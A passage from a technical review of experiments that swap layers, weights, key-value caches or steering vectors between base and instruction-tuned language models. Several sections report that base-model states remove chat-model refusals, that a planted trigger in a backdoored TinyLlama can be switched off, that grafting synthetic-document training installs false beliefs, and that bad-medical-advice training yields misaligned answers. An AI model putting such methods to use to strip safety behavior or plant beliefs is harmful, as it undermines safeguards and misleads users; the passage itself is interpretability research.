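The rows with a very late boundary are weak evidence, because a hybrid with 30 of 32 base layers is almost the base model by construction. The middle rows are stronger evidence. With 15 base layers in Llama 2 or Tülu 3, more than half the network is still tuned, yet the hybrid's predictions are already closer to the base model's than to the tuned model's.

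The inertia varies in degree. A later section covers models whose tuned upper layers have strong effects of their own on base states. Sharma and Trivedi also ran hybrids with tuned layers below base layers, and another section compares this arrangement with the reverse.

### Is it the size of the change or its content?

Replacing a state with one a full state-length away might damage a model so much that it loses whatever it learned last. If so, the return to base behavior would not be evidence of compatibility. Sharma and Trivedi ruled this out by putting other states at the same boundary. They tested refusal in Llama 2 chat and the model trained on bad medical advice, a version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with the clean original as donor. The medical model's hybrids answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, and a judge model scored 280 answers per condition.

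| State at the boundary | Llama 2 chat, layer 10: refusals | Llama 2 chat, layer 10: degenerate | Medical model: misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97% | 0% | 35% |
| Donor's, same prompt | 28% | 38% | 4% at layer 10 |
| Own state plus noise as large as $d$ | 98% | 1% | 23–39% at all layers |
| Own state plus $d$ in a random direction | 96% | 4% | 23–39% at all layers |
| Donor's, unrelated text | 0% | 97% | No coherent answers |
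| Average state over many prompts | 0% | 100% | No coherent answers |

In the medical model, the clean states lowered the misaligned share from 35% to 19% at layer 8, to 4% at layer 10, and to 0–3% from layer 12 on. Noise of the same size produced no such drop at any layer.

At layer 10 of Llama 2, the noise was about as large as the state, yet the model still refused in proper sentences. A random vector in thousands of dimensions has little overlap with the directions to which the upper layers respond, so $Jd$ stays small even though $d$ is large. States from unrelated text made the output collapse because, although they are natural states, they carry the wrong content. So the upper layers need a state that encodes the current prompt in a form they can process, and the base model supplies one.

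TinyLlama, a small model with a planted trigger phrase, was the one exception to the collapse. States from unrelated text switched the trigger off, but only 3% to 7% of the output was degenerate. Fluent text alone therefore does not prove that a state fits the prompt.

Much of the real $d$ also seems to have little effect on refusal. It points in much the same direction for every prompt, with an average cosine between prompts of 0.85 to 0.91 in Llama 2. Adding this shared part, the average difference, to the tuned model's state at layer 10 still left the model refusing 94% of the time. The smaller part of $d$, which varies with the prompt and the token, reversed the behavior.

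Moving the state from tuned towards base had no visible effect up to the halfway point. Refusals fell between three quarters of the way and full replacement. This doesn't rule out a first-order response, even though it looks non-linear, because the log-odds of refusal can fall steadily while the refusal rate stays near 100% until they approach zero.

The match between layers doesn't have to be exact, either. When Sharma and Trivedi supplied base states from two layers too low, Llama 2 chat refused 43% of requests and produced 32% degenerate text, close to the result with the correct layer. States from four layers too high led to 79% degenerate text in Llama 2 and 86% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only 16% in Tülu 3. The way a model encodes a prompt evidently changes gradually with depth.

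### Why the coordinates stay the same

A transformer's architecture doesn't determine what each direction in its residual stream represents. Suppose we rotate the entire residual stream of a model that normalizes its layer inputs, so that every state $h$ becomes $Qh$ for some rotation $Q$. If we change every matrix that reads from the stream from $W$ to $WQ^\top$, it still computes $WQ^\top Q h = Wh$. If we also rotate the output of every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, the new model gives exactly the same answers as the old one. (RMSNorm doesn't interfere, since a rotation preserves length and the reading matrices can absorb the learned scales.) But a layer from one model wouldn't work in the other unless its inputs and outputs were rotated to match.

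Two models trained from different random weights generally end up with different coordinates, but fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates. Rotating the whole residual stream, with the weights adjusted to match, changes neither the outputs nor the loss, so the gradient has no component that would cause such a rotation. Common optimizers such as AdamW scale each weight's step separately, so their updates can rotate the stream slightly, but doing so still doesn't lower the loss.

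CKA can't confirm this account. It ignores rotations, so a model and its rotated copy would score 1. Zhou ran a more direct test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The main measure, an interaction, is how much more the tuned late layers favor the tuned model's next token when they receive tuned states than when they receive base states. A positive value could mean that the late layers depend on something the tuned early layers compute, or that the base states hold the right information in rotated coordinates.

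Zhou therefore used half of each pair's prompts to find the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two sets of states, a method known as orthogonal Procrustes. Let the rows of $X_B$ and $X_T$ be centered base and tuned states. The method solves

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \; \lVert X_B Q - X_T \rVert_F$$

If mismatched coordinates caused the interaction, applying $Q$ to the other half of the prompts should reduce it. The average interaction was 1.609 logits before alignment and 1.615 after, so no single rotation explains the effect. A mismatch could still be the cause if it differs between kinds of prompt or stretches some directions more than others.

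Laubrock gives separate evidence from probes, linear classifiers that detect a property from a model's states. A probe depends on particular directions, so it should fail on a second model whose coordinates differ. Laubrock trained probes to tell human from AI text on one checkpoint and applied them to the other. At the text positions, the average loss was at most 0.15 *d′* at any depth, across six model families. Many of these probes were almost perfect, which could hide a loss, but on short chat messages, where they were less accurate, the largest loss was 0.16. The losses were also small for Gemma 3, despite its low CKA. At the answer position, the average loss in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9, so tuning does rearrange the stream there.

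### Models without a common ancestor

Models that don't share an origin need a learned translation between their layers. *Generalization from Starvation* (Baek, Li and Tegmark, 2024) connected pairs of language models with a linear stitching layer trained to predict the next token. This worked across sizes and families. For instance, the lower layers of Mistral 7B could feed into the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned. The hybrids wrote readable text and predicted the test data slightly worse than the original models. The embedding layer was extremely hard to connect to anything, which suggests that the first few layers transform the tokens drastically.

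Chen, Merullo and colleagues joined models of different sizes from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). The models' streams differ in width, so states can't be copied directly between them. The team instead trained two maps of the form $h \mapsto hP + b$, one in each direction, to reproduce the other model's state at the joint. With the lower layers of Gemma 2 2B under the upper layers of the 9B version, the loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the intact 9B model, and perplexity rose from 10.6 to 26.6. With the 9B model below and the 2B model above, the loss rose by 0.21. Across three pairs and both directions, the increase in loss ranged from 0.21 to 0.92.

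On the same scale, all of Laubrock's hybrids of one model lie within about 0.14 of each other without any map. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but it gives an idea of how much a shared origin helps.

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) combined the most distant pair of models, Pythia and RWKV. Pythia is a transformer, while RWKV is a recurrent network that summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of attending back to them. The researchers chose this pair to make the job easy, since both models have 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer. Yet the average CKA between layers at the same depth was only 0.05, hardly more than the 0.03 between layers at different depths. The researchers explain that equal width doesn't help when training has given each model its own coordinate system.

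Kotama and colleagues froze both models and trained a converter with 268.5 million weights, which recovered 56% to 59% of the variance in the other model's states. The hybrids could answer multiple-choice questions, and one with five Pythia layers below 27 RWKV layers had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from RWKV alone. But no hybrid matched Pythia, the stronger parent, and the ability to predict Wikipedia text dropped sharply. The converter accounts for some of the loss, since it recovered only about 70% of the variance even when translating a model's states back into the same model's coordinates.

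### Adding a weight change instead of copying layers

If the tuned model still processes the stream much as the base model does, a weight change learned in the base model should also work in the tuned one. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested this. They call the method grafting, like Panigrahi and colleagues, but they add a change to the existing weights and replace none of them. They train the base model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and reports that present a false fact or an unusual trait as real. The resulting weight change $\Delta$ then goes into the tuned model:

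$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side adds two changes that were both learned from the base model, which is why this might imitate training on the documents first and tuning afterwards. It is accurate as long as neither change alters the effect of the other. A layer transplant depends on a similar assumption, but its two sets of weights sit at different depths, while here they overlap in every layer.

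The installed beliefs carried over almost completely. In Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, the grafted models treated the invented companies and people from the documents as real about 98% of the time, compared with 95% for tuned models trained on the documents directly. Grafting also did less damage elsewhere, for example to the models' ability to tell real things from unrelated made-up ones. The method also worked in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. In Olmo 3 32B, the team trained a single change before any instruction tuning, and it worked when added at every later stage (SFT, DPO and RL).

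Trained behavior carried over less reliably. On a 100-point scale for how strongly a model shows the intended trait, direct training raised Llama 3.3 70B from 27 to 75, while grafting raised it only to 43. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3 14B, which scored 61 with direct training and 54 with grafting.

The clearest failure came with training data in chat format. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on conversations containing bad medical advice. When they trained the tuned model directly, 15% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they trained the base model and grafted the change onto the tuned model, only 0.13% were. Multiplying the change by three raised this to 15.8%, with most answers still coherent, so the change contained the behavior but had too little effect at its normal strength. They saw this weak effect only with chat-format data, and attribute it to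 the mismatch between the weights the change was trained on and those it was added to. That would fit Laubrock's measurements, in which base and tuned states differ most at the position where the model has to answer.

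## Which transplanted layers make a base model follow instructions and chat?

Nobody seems to have shown that a particular block of tuned layers turns a base model into a chat model. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer a question instead of continuing it, keep to a requested format, and stop when its turn is over. Researchers have rarely tested whole-block transplants for these behaviors. Transplanting individual neurons and attention heads does make a base model follow format rules. Other experiments transferred much of a trained behavior to a model that lacked it, without copying any weights.

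### Swapping a fifth of the layers at a time

Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal blocks of layers, then swapped blocks between the base model and its SFT version in both directions. They used OLMo 2 at four sizes, from 1B to 32B, and Mistral 7B. In their survey of open models, only these two families had a version tuned with SFT and no later stage.

They describe the results as an inverted U, in which swapping a middle block sometimes helps a little and swapping the first or last block hurts. The changes are tiny. Swapping the first, middle and last blocks of OLMo 2 13B changed its MMLU score by −0.001, +0.003 and −0.002, respectively.

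MMLU's full test set has about 14,000 questions. Suppose a swap changes the outcome on 5% of them, about 700, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. Accuracy would then typically move by about 0.002, so the reported changes are about what chance would produce. On the 1,000-question sample that Zhao and colleagues used for much of their other analysis, a change of 0.003 is three questions. They reply that the same trend appears across tests and models, which is better evidence than any single value, but a consistent trend could still have little to do with chat.

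One reason is the choice of tests. MMLU contains exam questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. WikiText measures how well a model predicts encyclopedia text, and ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Only MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat requests, resembles a conversation. Zhao and colleagues did not test the swapped models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, although they used its texts to compare the models' internal states. A base model can already do much of what the knowledge tests require, so a transplant may have little room to raise its scores.

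The other reason is that a layer can affect how well a hybrid works without holding anything that SFT taught. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the late layers are more tightly coupled to their neighbors, so replacing them does more damage. If so, the dips at the two ends reflect how well the parts fit together rather than where the new behavior is.

A second experiment had much larger effects. Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA updates in only some of the five blocks, instead of swapping finished layers, and scored the results on GSM8K. In OLMo 2 7B, training a single intermediate block gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training every layer. In the 13B model, training the middle three blocks gave 30%, all five gave 27%, and the first alone gave 22%. These results show where new training works best for mathematics, which is useful for fine-tuning with less compute, but an SFT run that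 was free to change every layer may have put its changes elsewhere.

### The neurons and heads behind a format rule

Sun and colleagues tested individual attention heads and MLP neurons on behaviors that a base model clearly lacks. Their six tasks, taken from IFEval, were to write without commas, put a title in double angle brackets, divide the reply into sections, wrap it in quotation marks, highlight a number of passages, and write entirely in English capitals. They mainly used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and ran further tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B.

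The researchers scored an internal state because running every candidate hybrid and reading its replies would have taken far too long. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Extract an instruction direction.** Run the tuned model on prompts $x_i^{+}$ that contain the instruction and on the same prompts without it, $x_i^{-}$. At one layer and token position, which they call the anchor, average the difference between the two residual streams:

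$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_a(x_i^{+}) - z_a(x_i^{-})\big]$$

2. **Measure how far the base model falls short.** Let $s(M,x)$ be the similarity between model $M$'s state at the anchor and $v$. For a prompt with the instruction, the gap between the tuned model $T$ and the base model $B$ is

$$G(x) = s(T,x) - s(B,x)$$

3. **Copy one component.** For a neuron $c$, copy the weights that determine when it activates and those that determine what it writes to the stream. For an attention head, copy only the query and output weights, because several heads in the newer Llama models share their keys and values.

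4. **Score the share of the gap that the copy closes:**

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{s(B_{c\leftarrow T},\,x) - s(B,x)}{G(x)}\right]$$

This is the recovered share $R$, computed with an internal similarity instead of a behavioral score. The division is done for each prompt before averaging, so a few prompts with very small gaps could dominate the average.

To choose the anchor layer, Sun and colleagues added the direction to the base model's stream at each layer in turn and measured how often the model then followed the instruction. They chose layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B and 27 of 40 in the 13B, all between 61% and 68% of the way up. Adding the direction there brought the base models close to their tuned versions on all six tasks, and slightly past them on a few. The direction therefore affects the text, at least when someone adds it by hand.

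The capital-letters direction also becomes easier to interpret in deeper layers. In Llama 2 13B, the vocabulary tokens closest to it look random at layers 3, 10 and 15, but at layer 20 they include "capital", "letters" and "upper". Most directions in the lower half of the network can't be interpreted this clearly.

Most of the highest-scoring weights belonged to MLP neurons in the early layers. Activation patching of the same components instead favored attention heads in the middle layers. Based on these results, the paper proposes that early neurons carry the new response to an instruction, middle heads then collect it and pass it on, and late neurons turn it into words.

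Experiments that remove or insert components support the division between neurons and heads. When Sun and colleagues disabled a few middle heads in the tuned model, it largely stopped following instructions. Copying those heads into the base model helped little, so they were necessary but far from sufficient. The early neurons mattered much more in both tests. They also worked as a group, since disabling a fairly small set caused a sudden collapse even though no single neuron had much effect. The effects of late neurons added up more evenly.

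But part of the proposed order follows from the method. Layers above the anchor can't change the state at the anchor, so every component there would score zero. Sun and colleagues had to score those late components separately, by how far each moved the base model's next-token probabilities towards the tuned model's. They therefore imposed the split at the anchor between components that form the instruction and components that carry it out. The contrast between early neurons and middle heads is a real finding, because both are below the anchor. In a check on the 8B model with the capital-letters task, scoring by next-token probabilities picked out nearly the same components.

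They also traced which neurons supply the 20 most important middle heads. On average, 34% to 37% of the traced neurons were also on the list from weight patching, far more than expected by chance among the over 100,000 neurons below the anchor. But both rankings multiply a gradient by the same weight changes, which would produce some overlap by itself.

The map is also less exact for neurons than for heads. Testing every neuron in Llama 2 13B by copying it took about 20 days, so Sun and colleagues instead ranked the neurons in 28 seconds with the gradient approximation from the first section. The approximation recovered 80% of the exact test's top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but only 53% in the 8B and 49% in the 13B.

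Copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model restored much of the tuned model's accuracy on the six tasks. In printed examples, the base model wrote in capitals or put its title in the required brackets once it had the tuned neurons. But the top-ranked neurons for different tasks overlapped little, and copying the 2,000 early neurons found for one task usually helped that task most. There may be no single set of neurons for following instructions in general.

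These text checks only partly remove the limits of scoring a direction. Sun and colleagues kept only the six tasks for which they could extract a strong direction and dropped the rest of IFEval, so the results leave out any behavior that doesn't show up as one direction at one position. The text checks also test only whether the output follows a rule, not whether it is a sensible reply. A model can pass the capital-letters check by repeating one capitalized sentence up to the 512-token limit, and the comma check by writing nonsense without commas.

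### More tuned matrices, worse results

In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied individual weight matrices between Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version. Each matrix is larger than a single neuron but smaller than a whole layer. The model has 182 of them, seven in each of its 26 layers. To choose which to copy, they ran both models on the same problems and measured the average absolute value of each matrix's output. They then copied the 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 matrices for which this average differed most between the two models.

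The test was 50 mathematics problems. A model got credit only if it put the correct final answer in a box, as the prompt required. Yoon and colleagues also varied how many tokens the model could write, and always copied from the model that scored better at that limit into the one that scored worse. These are the best results at each limit:

| Token limit | Base model | Instruct model | Host | Matrices copied | Hybrid |
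|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 6% | Instruct | 128 | 10% |
| 64 | 8% | 8% | Base | 32 | 8% |
| 128 | 6% | 22% | Base | 64 | 10% |
| 256 | 6% | 36% | Base | 64 | 12% |
| 512 | 6% | 30% | Base | 64 | 14% |

At the three longer limits, 64 matrices did better than 128. Adding more must eventually help, since a model with every tuned matrix is nearly the instruct model. If the dip is real, the parts of a hybrid with 70% of the tuned matrices fit together worse than those of a hybrid with 35%. But the dip may well be noise, since the rise from 6% to 14% is only from three solved problems to seven, and it is the best of five attempts.

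The scores also depend on more than mathematical ability. Yoon and colleagues turned random sampling off, so a model should write the same first 32 tokens whatever the token limit, but the base model's score falls from 10% to 6% as the limit rises. A correct answer can stop counting only because of what the model writes after it, as one would expect if the base model answers and then keeps writing. The instruct model's drop from 36% to 30% suggests that its score is also sensitive to extra text. A 32-token limit leaves little room to reason, which puts a model that works through the problem first at a disadvantage, and the usual direction of transfer reverses.

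Attention accounted for 57 of the 64 copied matrices (89%), compared with 57% of all the matrices. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning acts on how tokens exchange information. But they selected matrices by comparing only the average size of outputs, which favors matrices whose outputs are already large and misses changes in direction that don't affect size. Sun and colleagues, who selected parts by their effect, instead found an emphasis on MLP neurons. Without a comparison against 64 randomly chosen matrices, we can't tell how much the selection contributed. Yoon and colleagues also don't report the depth of the matrices, so their experiment provides little evidence about which layers matter.

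### Exchanging what the model stored while reading

Transplanting layers changes how a model processes both the prompt and its own reply. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separated these two effects. As a model reads, every attention part computes a key and a value for each token and stores them in the *key-value cache*. The keys help determine which earlier tokens a later token attends to, and the values hold the information it receives from them. In an ordinary transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache. Loos and Eberle had one model read the prompt, then gave its cache to the other model, which wrote the reply with its own weights.

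They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion weights on each of 12 narrow tasks, using LoRA. The tasks fall into three groups:

- conventions, such as always answering in German or in lowercase
- dispositions, such as agreeing with false claims or giving harmful answers after training on bad medical advice
- capabilities, such as extracting a record from a text or transcribing Georgian words into phonetic symbols

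Conventions mostly transferred with the cache. The original model usually adopted the new convention when it generated its reply using the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model usually lost it when using the original's cache. Dispositions also transferred, but less completely. After the medical training, 7.2% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B's answers were misaligned. None of the original model's answers were misaligned with its own cache, but 4.8% were when it received the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and every token of the reply. Capabilities mostly stayed with the weights, and the original model still extracted no records correctly when using the fine-tuned model's cache.

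To see which tokens mattered, Loos and Eberle replaced the cache one position at a time. After the first $k$ positions, they compared the host's next-token probabilities with those of both intact models:

$$s(k) = \frac{D_{\text{orig}}(k)}{D_{\text{tuned}}(k) + D_{\text{orig}}(k)}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence from one of the two models, so $s$ is 0 when the host predicts like the original model and 1 when it predicts like the fine-tuned one.

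The jumps came at tokens of the system prompt and the chat template, especially the last token before the reply, while the user's request made little difference. Qwen3.5 4B, which had no system prompt, shows this most clearly. With the fine-tuned cache used up to the end of the user's request, $s$ was still between 0.02 and 0.17 for the conventions and dispositions. Nearly the whole shift came from the nine template tokens between the request and the reply. These tokens are the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores a behavior at these fixed positions, where the reply can draw on it. Laubrock's measurements at the answer position fit this account.

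Loos and Eberle call their three starting models "base" models, but all three were already instruction-tuned, so the cache changed the style of models that could already chat. They cite a closer comparison by Minder and colleagues (2025), who combined a chat model's states at the template tokens with its base model's states everywhere else. This recovered much of the chat model's output distribution.

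How much a model relies on its cache also depends on how heavily it was trained. On the German task, Qwen2.5 7B trained at the usual learning rate of $10^{-5}$ stopped answering in German when given the original model's cache. When trained at ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA update had a similar effect. At a rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 97% of the trained model's replies stayed in German with the original model's cache. The original model, given the trained model's cache, answered in German only 21% of the time. Heavier training seems to put more of the behavior into the weights used to generate the reply.

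That may explain an apparent conflict with an earlier result. Llama 2 Chat kept refusing harmful requests when Sharma and Trivedi replaced its states only at the prompt, whereas Loos and Eberle's lightly trained models stopped refusing. A released chat model has had far more training than a LoRA run on 3,000 examples provides, so its template tokens may account for a smaller share of its behavior.

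### An assistant without any tuned layers

If tuning mostly activates what a base model can already do, a much smaller change than a set of layers might be enough. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a test of this idea on Qwen3 4B. The experimenter froze the base model and trained only *steering vectors*, which are fixed vectors added to the stream:

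$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + v_l$$

One vector for each of the 36 layers adds up to about 92,000 trained parameters. The better version used three vectors per layer, at different points inside the layer, for about 276,000 parameters, less than 0.01% of the model. The vectors were trained with the ordinary next-token objective on between 100 and 20,000 conversations from a public SFT collection.

Two of the eleven training runs produced gibberish. In the best of the others, the frozen base model answered as an assistant, referred to itself as an AI and often ended its turn correctly. Another language model graded the replies on 25 tasks for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and stopping, and the steered model scored close to the official instruction-tuned version. Its main weakness was stopping. With the vectors that worked best in practice, the model typically managed six to eight exchanges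 before it began writing the user's messages itself, and it did so sooner when the requests were repetitive, such as a series of sums. Training on more conversations made stopping worse, perhaps because it also trained the vectors to predict what users write.

The evidence is informal, because the test set was small and the experimenter disagreed with the grader about which run was best. Still, each vector is the same for every prompt and every token, so it can't contain the answer to a particular question, and only the base layers can interpret the request. Qwen3's base model may have seen many assistant conversations during pretraining, which would make this easier.

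Because of this result, a successful layer transplant reveals less about what the copied layers do. If copying layers 10 to 20 made Qwen3's base model chat, those layers might contain mechanisms for conversation, or they might only shift the residual stream roughly as a fixed vector could. Comparing the transplant with steering vectors would help distinguish the two. If a layer only supplies the shift, replacing it with its average effect on the residual stream should work about as well.

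### Turn-taking, stopping and answer format

The five experiments scored different parts of chat behavior:

| What moved into the model | Answer format | Stopping and turn-taking | Content of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of layers (Zhao and colleagues) | No separate score | No separate score | MT-Bench; tests of knowledge and skill |
| Heads and neurons (Sun and colleagues) | Six rules, checked by a program | No score | A few printed examples |
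| Weight matrices (Yoon and colleagues) | Boxed answer required for credit | No score | 50 mathematics problems |
| Stored keys and values (Loos and Eberle) | German, lowercase and others | Repetition loops only | Coherence, in models that could already chat |
| Trained steering vectors | Part of the grade for following instructions | Graded directly | Helpfulness and coherence |

Only the steering experiment graded whether the model stopped after answering, and it copied no tuned weights. This is a large gap in the evidence on transplants, because a hybrid may answer a question perfectly and then invent the user's next message. Failing to stop can also lower a hybrid's other scores, as it probably did in the Gemma tests.

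Stopping also depends on the output head, which most transplants don't replace. A chat model ends its turn by producing a special token. If that token was rare in the base model's pretraining data, the base model's output head may hardly be able to produce it, and a hybrid that keeps this head could fail to stop even with all the tuned layers it needs. Not every base model has this problem, since steering alone made the Qwen3 base model end many of its turns.

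A proper test of chat would run each hybrid twice, once with the base model's output head and once with the tuned one. It would count how often the hybrid ends its turn, writes the user's next message and keeps to the requested format. These counts could well peak at different depths. The capital-letters and quotation-marks tasks depend on largely different neurons even though both are rules about format, and ending a turn has less in common with either task than they have with each other.

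## Do tuned late layers work without the tuned early layers?

Suppose tuning has changed a model's late layers so that they make it more likely to open a reply with a direct answer. They might do this regardless of what the early layers pass to them, or only if tuned early layers have already encoded the text as a request. Swapping the late layers in the tuned model can't show which is true, because the early layers there are always tuned. Zhou therefore made the same swap twice, once above tuned early layers and once above base ones.

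### The four combinations

Zhou cuts the base model and the tuned model at the same depth, about 60% of the way through their layers. Combining each early part with each late part gives the two original models and two hybrids.

To score them, Zhou gives both intact models the same plain prompt, without a chat template, and lets each write its most probable token at every step. The two texts match until the models first choose different tokens. At that point, all four networks read the same text so far, and the score is the margin between the two choices:

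$$Y = \text{logit}(t_{\text{tuned}}) - \text{logit}(t_{\text{base}})$$

Write $Y_{BT}$ for the margin with base early layers and tuned late layers, and so on for the others, with the early part always first. Swapping in the tuned late layers has one effect after base states and another after tuned states:

$$\Delta_B = Y_{BT} - Y_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_T = Y_{TT} - Y_{TB}$$

The quantity of interest is the difference between them:

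$$C = \Delta_T - \Delta_B$$

$C$ is near zero if the tuned late layers favor the tuned model's token equally whether they receive base or tuned states, and positive if they favor it more when they receive tuned states. It is the interaction from the four-layer example, but measured in logits and between the two parts of the network instead of layers 2 and 3.

The main test used 600 prompts. Half were conversational, and the rest were divided equally between format instructions and safety. Zhou ran them on five released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. On average over the pairs, the tuned late layers raised the margin by 0.759 logits after base states and by 2.439 after tuned states, so

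$$C = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680$$

The tuned late layers work without the tuned early layers, but at a little under a third of their usual strength. $C$ was positive in every pair, from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral. The 95% interval around the average, 1.60 to 1.76, accounts only for variation in the choice of prompts, so another five pairs could well give a different average.

The margin differed by 4.991 logits between the two intact models, which is enough to fill in all four combinations relative to the base model:

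| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | 0 | +0.759 |
| Tuned early layers | +2.552 | +4.991 |

Tuned late layers alone produce 15% of the shift, and tuned early layers alone produce 51%. The other 34% appears only when both are present. The early part is larger, with 19 of the 32 layers in an 8B Llama model.

Zhou calls $C$ *upstream dependence*, meaning that the late layers depend on the layers before them. But $C$ equally measures how much the early layers' effect depends on the late layers. Tuned early layers add 2.552 logits under base late layers and 4.232 under tuned ones, again a difference of 1.680. So a positive $C$ could also mean that the early layers learned to supply something that only the tuned late layers can use.

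Each token pair comes from a place where the models disagree, which makes $Y_{TT}$ positive and $Y_{BB}$ negative. This guarantees a large total shift but not a positive interaction $C$, because $C$ adds the two terms together, so one raises it and the other lowers it. One of the models below has a negative interaction.

### How often the top token changes

A shift of one or two logits matters only if it changes what the model writes. Swapping in the tuned late layers changed the top choice to the instruct model's token in 22.3% of cases when they received states from the base early layers, and in 51.3% when they received states from the tuned early layers. The second figure could hardly have been much higher, because in roughly half of the cases the tuned early layers had already made that token the top choice with the base late layers in place.

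The swap changed the top token about equally often after base states (48.6% of cases) and tuned states (52.9%). Nearly all of the changes after tuned states were to the instruct model's token, while more than half of those after base states were to some other token. The tuned late layers therefore still change many predictions without the tuned early layers, but often not to the token that tuning favored.

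On a second set of prompts, mostly exam questions and school mathematics, Zhou found that the tuned late layers even lowered the margin by 1.18 logits after base states. This test used Gemma 3 4B instead of the 32B model. $C$ was 1.81, so the same layers raised the margin by about 0.6 after tuned states.

### Seven models tuned from one base

The five pairs differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in tuning, so Zhou compared seven released models that all started from the Llama 3.1 8B base, using the same 1,400 prompts and boundary. $C$ ranged from −0.54 in OpenMath2, which Nvidia tuned on solutions to mathematics problems, to +2.20 in the final version of Tülu 3. It was also clearly positive in Meta's instruct model, in the chat model Hermes 3, and in a DeepSeek model trained on the written reasoning of the larger R1.

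On the instruction and format prompts, the two late-layer effects were as follows, in logits:

| Tuned model | After base states | After tuned states | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 1.07 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| Tülu 3, final | 1.04 | 2.41 | 1.37 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.05 |
| OpenMath2 | 1.41 | 1.05 | −0.36 |

Except for Tülu 3 after SFT, the models differ much less in the first column than in the second. The instruction-tuned models differ from OpenMath2 mainly in how much their late layers gain from tuned early layers.

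Each row uses that model's own disagreements with the base, so the three Tülu rows aren't strictly comparable. Zhou also scored all three checkpoints on the same token pairs, taken from the first disagreements between the base and the final model. The SFT checkpoint's $C$ was 29% of the final model's, and the DPO checkpoint's was 84%. In OLMo 2, the shares were 40% and 85%. These pairs might favor the final model, but in Tülu, $C$ also rose from SFT (0.40) to DPO (1.15) to the final model (1.32) on the SFT checkpoint's own disagreements.

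The increase might come from DPO itself, which would suggest that preference training ties early and late layers together, but it might also come from DPO's data or from training for longer. Each checkpoint contains all the training before it, and nobody has run the stages in another order or given SFT the same amount of extra training.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, crossed two tuned checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the SFT and final versions, and looked for an interaction between them on addition problems. The experiment copied states from a problem with the opposite carry and measured how far the upper layers shifted towards the digit that the other carry would give. At layer 27, the interaction was −0.025 nats, with an interval that included zero. This is weak evidence that the two versions' layers are interchangeable.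 It rests on 15 pairs of problems, and in a stricter test on 64 others the copied states had almost no effect and never produced the predicted answer. An intervention with so little effect would show no interaction even if the layers were not interchangeable.

Zhou also tested whether any further training produces a positive $C$. The test used two LoRA adapters that continued the base model's pretraining, one on code and one on biomedical text. Both improved prediction of held-out text in their domain by nearly 5%, but on the main prompts $C$ was −0.002 for the code adapter and +0.018 for the biomedical one. The biomedical adapter reached +0.28 on biomedical prompts. So further training doesn't automatically make the early and late layers depend on each other. But $C$ is measured in logits, so an adapter that barely changes the answers will have a small $C$ no matter how much its layers depend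 on each other.

### A mathematics model whose late layers work on base states

On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers have a large effect that does not measurably depend on its tuned early layers. The late layers raised the margin by 3.43 logits after base states, more than four times the average for the instruct models, and by 3.28 logits after OpenMath2's own states. The difference, $C$, is −0.15, with an interval from −0.45 to +0.13.

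The prompts aren't the reason. On the same mathematics prompts, the instruction-tuned Llama models had an average $C$ of +1.67.

Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already compute much of what mathematics requires, and that tuning mainly improved how the late layers use the result. Following instructions may be different because the right continuation depends on what kind of reply the prompt calls for, and the late layers can use this information only after earlier layers have computed it. This is plausible, but the four combinations don't test it directly. The difference also can't simply be between mathematics and chat, because the DeepSeek reasoning model has a clearly positive $C$.

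An older experiment provides related evidence. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning builds a new mechanism for a task or strengthens one that the base model already has. In their object-tracking task, the model reads which of seven boxes each object is in, then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The original Llama 7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

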